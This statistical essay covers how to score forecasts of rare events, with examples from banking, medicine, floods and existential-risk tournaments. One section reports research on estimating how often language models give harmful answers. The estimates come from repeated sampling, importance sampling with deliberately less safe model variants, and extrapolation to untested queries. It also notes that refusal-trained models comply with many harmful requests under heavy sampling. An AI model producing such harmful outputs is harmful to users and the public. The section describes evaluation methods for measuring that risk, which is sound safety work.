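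An insurer's prices depend on the probability itself, not just on whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose an insurer covers each of the same payments for €500 and charges the expected loss. If its probability estimates are shrunk halfway to the base rate, total premiums still equal the expected claims of €32,500. But low-risk customers pay 21 cents for cover with an expected loss of 10 cents. If a competitor with better probabilities attracts all of them, the insurer collects €13,375 from the remaining customers and expects to pay €23,500 in claims.

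### Net benefit and the Brier score in medicine

Medical researchers often apply the same reasoning without putting a price on each outcome. They choose a threshold t, which fixes how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and calculate

net benefit = (events caught)/n − (false alarms)/n × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of cases. In the bank's case, t/(1 − t) is 1/499, because a caught fraud saves €499 after the cost of the check and a needless check wastes €1. The true probabilities catch 47 frauds with 9,953 needless checks, for a net benefit of 27 frauds per 100,000 payments. The model shrunk toward the base rate manages 18.

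At the 10% threshold, the ADNEX model from the background section classified 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones as high-risk, out of 894. The net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443. Treating every woman as high-risk would catch all 434 malignant tumours but produce 460 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to sparing 130 women in every 1,000 an unnecessary extensive operation without missing any cancers.

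A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Its advocates, including Assel and colleagues, have argued that it reflects clinical use and that the Brier score doesn't. The two are more closely related than the dispute suggests, since Flores and colleagues show that net benefit is a rescaled version of the average loss at the same threshold:

net benefit = base rate − (average loss)/(1 − t)

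As before, a false alarm has a loss of t and a miss has a loss of 1 − t. Net benefit and this loss therefore rank models in the same order at any one threshold. At t = 1/2, net benefit is accuracy minus the accuracy of always predicting "no event". The Brier score averages the loss over all thresholds, and the disagreement is about which thresholds the average should include.

Hoessly defends the Brier score on other grounds, arguing that it measures how close the probabilities are to the true ones and that analysing the clinical consequences is a second step. Net benefit is not strictly proper, so it can't replace the first step. Suppose a model gave the bank's 90,000 low-risk payments a probability of 0.19% instead of 0.02%. Its net benefit at the 0.2% threshold would not change. But if the price of a check fell to 20 cents, the threshold would fall to 0.04%, and the bank would spend €18,000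 checking those payments to prevent €9,000 of fraud.

### How many cases it takes to tell 0.001 from 0.002

The bank's decision depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.002, so it matters how quickly data can settle such a question. Suppose two models give every case a probability of 0.001 and 0.002, and one of them is right. Each event multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 2, and each non-event multiplies them by 0.998/0.999, or about 0.999. After 10,000 cases, the evidence depends on how many events occurred:

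| Events in 10,000 cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22 to 1 for 0.001 |
| 15 | 1.5 to 1 for 0.002 |
| 20 | 48 to 1 for 0.002 |

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows on average by the excess log score of the wrong model, which is 0.00031 per case if the true probability is 0.001 and 0.00039 if it is 0.002. A ratio of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching it takes about 9,700 cases on average for 0.001 and 7,700 for 0.002. Because of chance variation, the ratio reaches 20 in favour of the right model only about 60% of the time with 10,000 cases.

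The number of cases needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability. Telling one in a million from two in a million takes nearly 10 million cases, and more if the events cluster, as frauds and floods often do. A better test would not help much. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which establishes that no test with the same rate of false positives detects the difference more often than the likelihood ratio test.

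### Rare harmful outputs of language models

Developers of language models have an advantage over banks and hospitals because they can generate as many cases as they can pay for. They also have to care about very small probabilities. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model will give one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

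*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual tests miss most of this risk. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each complying with 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to every request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The single-answer test has the same weakness as accuracy at a threshold of 1/2, because it records only which answer is most probable.

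Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and for rarer outputs even 10,000 is too few. If an output's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n answers almost always doesn't include it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that such a sample can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

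Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed. The researcher samples from an altered version of the system in which the rare output is more common, then weights each sample by its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million originally and 1% after the alteration. A sample of 1,000 will contain about ten such outputs, with an average weight of 0.0001. The estimate is 10 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in a million, which matches the original probability. Angell and colleagues used deliberately less safe versions of the models as the altered systems, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate probabilities of about 0.0001 from 500 samples.

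Wu and Hilton estimated much smaller probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, in three very small language models. Each was the probability that a random input would make a particular token the model's top-ranked output. They found the true probabilities by running each model on more than 4 billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

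Because the true probabilities were known, Wu and Hilton could score the estimates directly. They rejected squared error, which hardly registers errors this small, and used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability η and an estimate p, it is

η/p − ln(η/p) − 1

This is a proper score that depends only on the ratio of the two. It punishes underestimates more than overestimates, the reverse of the log score. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, place it in a family of proper scores whose weight on a small threshold c is proportional to 1/c^α. The choice of α controls which kind of error costs more:

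| Score | α | Penalty for a tenfold overestimate compared with a tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0 | 100 to 1 |
| Log score (near 0) | 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Balanced version | 1.5 | 1 to 1 |
| Itakura–Saito | 2 | 1 to 4.8 |

Parulekar and Liu also add a tiny constant to c, which keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero.

The choice of score changed which method did best. Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. Under the balanced score, it beat the best older method on two of the three models and tied on the third. Under a score with α = 2, which penalises underestimates heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer might reasonably prefer the older method if they fear missing a dangerous behaviour, but might prefer the new one if they have to pay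 to investigate every alarm.

They also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, which seems to contradict Wu and Hilton's ranking. But Wu and Hilton had passed every method's estimates through a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly to remove such zeros. Nobody could fit such a curve in practice, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

Even the reference values in such studies can be uncertain. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares methods against a probability of 0.0000124 that a small story-writing model produces a toxic text. This value is based on 13 toxic texts in 1,048,576 direct samples, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.000007 to 0.000021. Two methods' estimates could differ by a factor of two and both fall within that interval.

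Users will send queries that the developer never tested, so the developer must estimate the risk from those too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a small test. They estimate each query's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, then assume that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 0.000001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.0001. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more falls of a third give 6.1 and 4.1, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

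In tests on four models from Anthropic, 72% of these forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Some of the others must have been very far off, because the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, most of them harmless. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that later queries would resemble the tested ones. An attacker who adapts to the model would break that assumption, and sampling more of the old queries would not reveal the change.

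### Catastrophes that happen at most once

The next century will happen only once, so forecasts about it cannot be tested on a large sample. If two experts put the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.001 and 0.002, and each year counts as one case, reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 between their estimates would take nearly 10,000 years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe ordinary forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

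One possible substitute is to trust the long-term forecasts of people who forecast well on short-term questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested this idea with 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as artificial intelligence, nuclear war and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

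The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on these questions, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. A rule that always predicted no change did better than the typical individual, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% score almost the same on such questions.

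Four questions about progress in AI separated the groups more clearly:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depend on how fast AI improved, so the evidence in favour of the specialists is much weaker than the likelihood ratio of about 65 that independent outcomes would give. It could be closer to the evidence from a single question. A better forecast of a test score also does not establish that the same person is right about extinction.

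Asking people about an unlikely event can also change how probable they think it is. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about plans for the tournament, people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but once someone asks them to think about one, they overstate its probability.

Some decisions are the same whichever expert is right. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10,000, it is worth taking when the annual risk is above 0.0001, so it is worth taking whether the risk is 0.001 or 0.002. If it would prevent a loss of only 700, the threshold is about 0.0014, and the decision depends on which expert is right. The forecasting record is too short to settle that, so the decision has to be based on arguments about how the catastrophe might happen.

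### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to ask whether a forecast was good only after something terrible has happened. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people, the estimated chance of a large earthquake was about 0.001. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in 2012 over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. To judge whether the 0.001 estimate was reasonable, we would need to look at all the occasions with a similar estimate, nearly all of which pass without an earthquake.

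Evaluating forecasts only when the event occurred rewards exaggeration. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 1% has a log penalty of 4.6 each time the event happens, while a forecast of 100% has a penalty of zero. The evaluation leaves out the false alarms that would show the 100% forecast to be worse. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives a milder example, in which a shop runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether the forecast was too low. Even a calibrated forecast will look too low on days picked because the strawberries ran out.

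Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulation. The outcome was a number whose average varied from case to case, and three forecasters gave a probability distribution for it. The first knew the average in each case. The second ignored it and always gave the overall distribution. The third, the "extremist", knew the average but added 2.5 to it every time, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. These are their average log scores, with lower being better:

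| | All cases | Only the highest 5% of outcomes | Censored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the average | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Ignores the average | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist did by far the worst over all cases but the best when only the highest outcomes were counted. This reversal depended on how predictable the outcome was, and when the average determined the outcome almost completely, the honest forecaster did best even on the highest outcomes.

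The last column comes from a score that concentrates on high outcomes but is still proper. If the outcome is above the chosen level, here 1.64, the forecaster gets the usual log score. If it is below, the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome below that level. Ordinary days therefore still count, and every false alarm worsens the extremist's score. Another solution is to use the continuous ranked probability score, which sums Brier scores over all levels, but include only the levels of interest. This also put the extremist last, at 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the best forecaster.

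These scores avoid the dilemma, but they do not make small samples more informative. In one simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared the true distribution with one whose tails were too heavy, using samples with about five outcomes in the region of interest. When that region was far in the tail, the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which applies when one of the two forecasts is true, explains why. If both are wrong in different places, a weighted score can still help choose the one with smaller errors in the region that matters.

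### Checking the tail of a forecast

A calibration check can also concentrate on extremes. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) divide the question into how often a high level is exceeded and by how much. Suppose a weather service forecasts the full distribution of daily rainfall, and over 10,000 days it gives an average probability of 0.5% to more than 50 mm:

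1. To check occurrence, count the days with more than 50 mm. There should be about 50.
2. To check severity, take each of those days and look at how the forecast divided its probability among amounts above 50 mm. The actual amount should be above the median of that part half the time, in its top tenth 10% of the time, and so on.

A forecast can pass either check and fail the other. One that doubles the correct probability of every amount above 50 mm passes the severity check but predicts twice as many such days as occur. Another forecast might predict the right number of extreme days overall without identifying which days they will be. Extreme rain then usually falls on days forecast to be ordinary, in amounts far larger than the forecast allowed.

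The formal definition requires both checks to hold as the level rises toward the highest possible outcome. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds that tail calibration doesn't guarantee ordinary calibration. The paper proposes adding a penalty for poor tail calibration to the score that a model minimises in training. Like the checks, this penalty would rely on very few observations, since only about five of 50 extreme days would fall in the top tenth of the forecast's range.

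There is also a limit that more data cannot remove. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no scoring function can identify the quantities that statisticians use to describe extreme tails. An important one is the tail index, which measures how slowly the probability of ever larger outcomes falls. The proof is short:

1. Take two distributions, one with a light tail and one with a heavy tail. Mix them, with a share λ from the heavy one. However small λ is, the mixture has the heavy tail's index, because far enough out the heavy part dominates.
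2. Suppose there were a score whose expected value was lowest only for a correct statement of the index. Then "light" would score better at λ = 0 and "heavy" would score better at λ = 1.
3. The difference between the two expected scores changes in a straight line as λ goes from 0 to 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point "light" and "heavy" score equally well.
4. But "heavy" is the correct answer for every λ above zero and should score strictly better. The supposed score therefore cannot exist.

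The problem remains even when forecasters give the whole distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that a proper score can barely distinguish forecasts whose tails differ enormously. For example, mixing a forecast with a heavy-tailed distribution that has a weight of one in a billion leaves the expected score almost exactly the same, even though the new forecast gives vastly more probability to the most extreme outcomes. Allen and colleagues proved that using several scores together doesn't help.

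The result concerns the far end of the tail, beyond any fixed level. For a specific event, such as more than 100 mm of rain in a day, forecasting the true probability still gives the best expected Brier and log scores, and enough data will reveal an error. But no score can show that a forecast is still accurate at levels far beyond anything observed.

### When the size of the event matters

The bank loses €500 on every fraud, but the harm from floods, wars and epidemics varies enormously. Nassim Taleb, a statistician and former trader, argues that scores for yes-or-no forecasts miss what matters in such cases. His *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) distinguishes the probability of an event from the harm or benefit it brings. This distinction may matter little when outcomes follow something like a normal distribution, but it can matter a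 great deal when rare, huge outcomes dominate the total. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) shows that fatter tails can lower the chance of exceeding a given level while raising the expected cost.

Suppose two rivers each have a 1% chance per year of a flood that does more than €1 million of damage. Above that level, the damage follows a Pareto distribution, so a flood that passes €1 million has a probability of m^(−α) of exceeding €m million. The average damage of floods that pass €1 million is α/(α − 1) million euros.

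| | α | Average damage of a flood above €1 million | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First river | 3 | €1.5 million | €15,000 |
| Second river | 1.15 | €7.7 million | €77,000 |

A forecaster who says 1% for each river every year gets the best possible expected score for both. But a barrier that would prevent all this damage for €50,000 a year is worth building only on the second river.

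This example is consistent with the cost–loss rule, which needs the size of the loss, L, as well as a good probability. Forecasters can supply both by giving the probability of exceeding each of many levels of damage, since the area under the curve of those probabilities is the expected damage. These forecasts can then be evaluated with the continuous ranked probability score and the severity check, which both take account of the size of the damage.

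That answer works well for the first river, where floods of more than €100 million account for only 0.01% of the expected damage in the table. For the second river they account for half of it, although the chance of such a flood is only about one in 20,000 per year. No realistic record would be long enough to check that probability, so Taleb's objection still largely holds there. It no longer holds when something limits the loss. If an insurance contract pays no more than €1 million per flood, claims from floods above that level cost the insurer an average of €10,000 a year on either river, and the insurer can price them using only the yes-or-no forecast of 1%.
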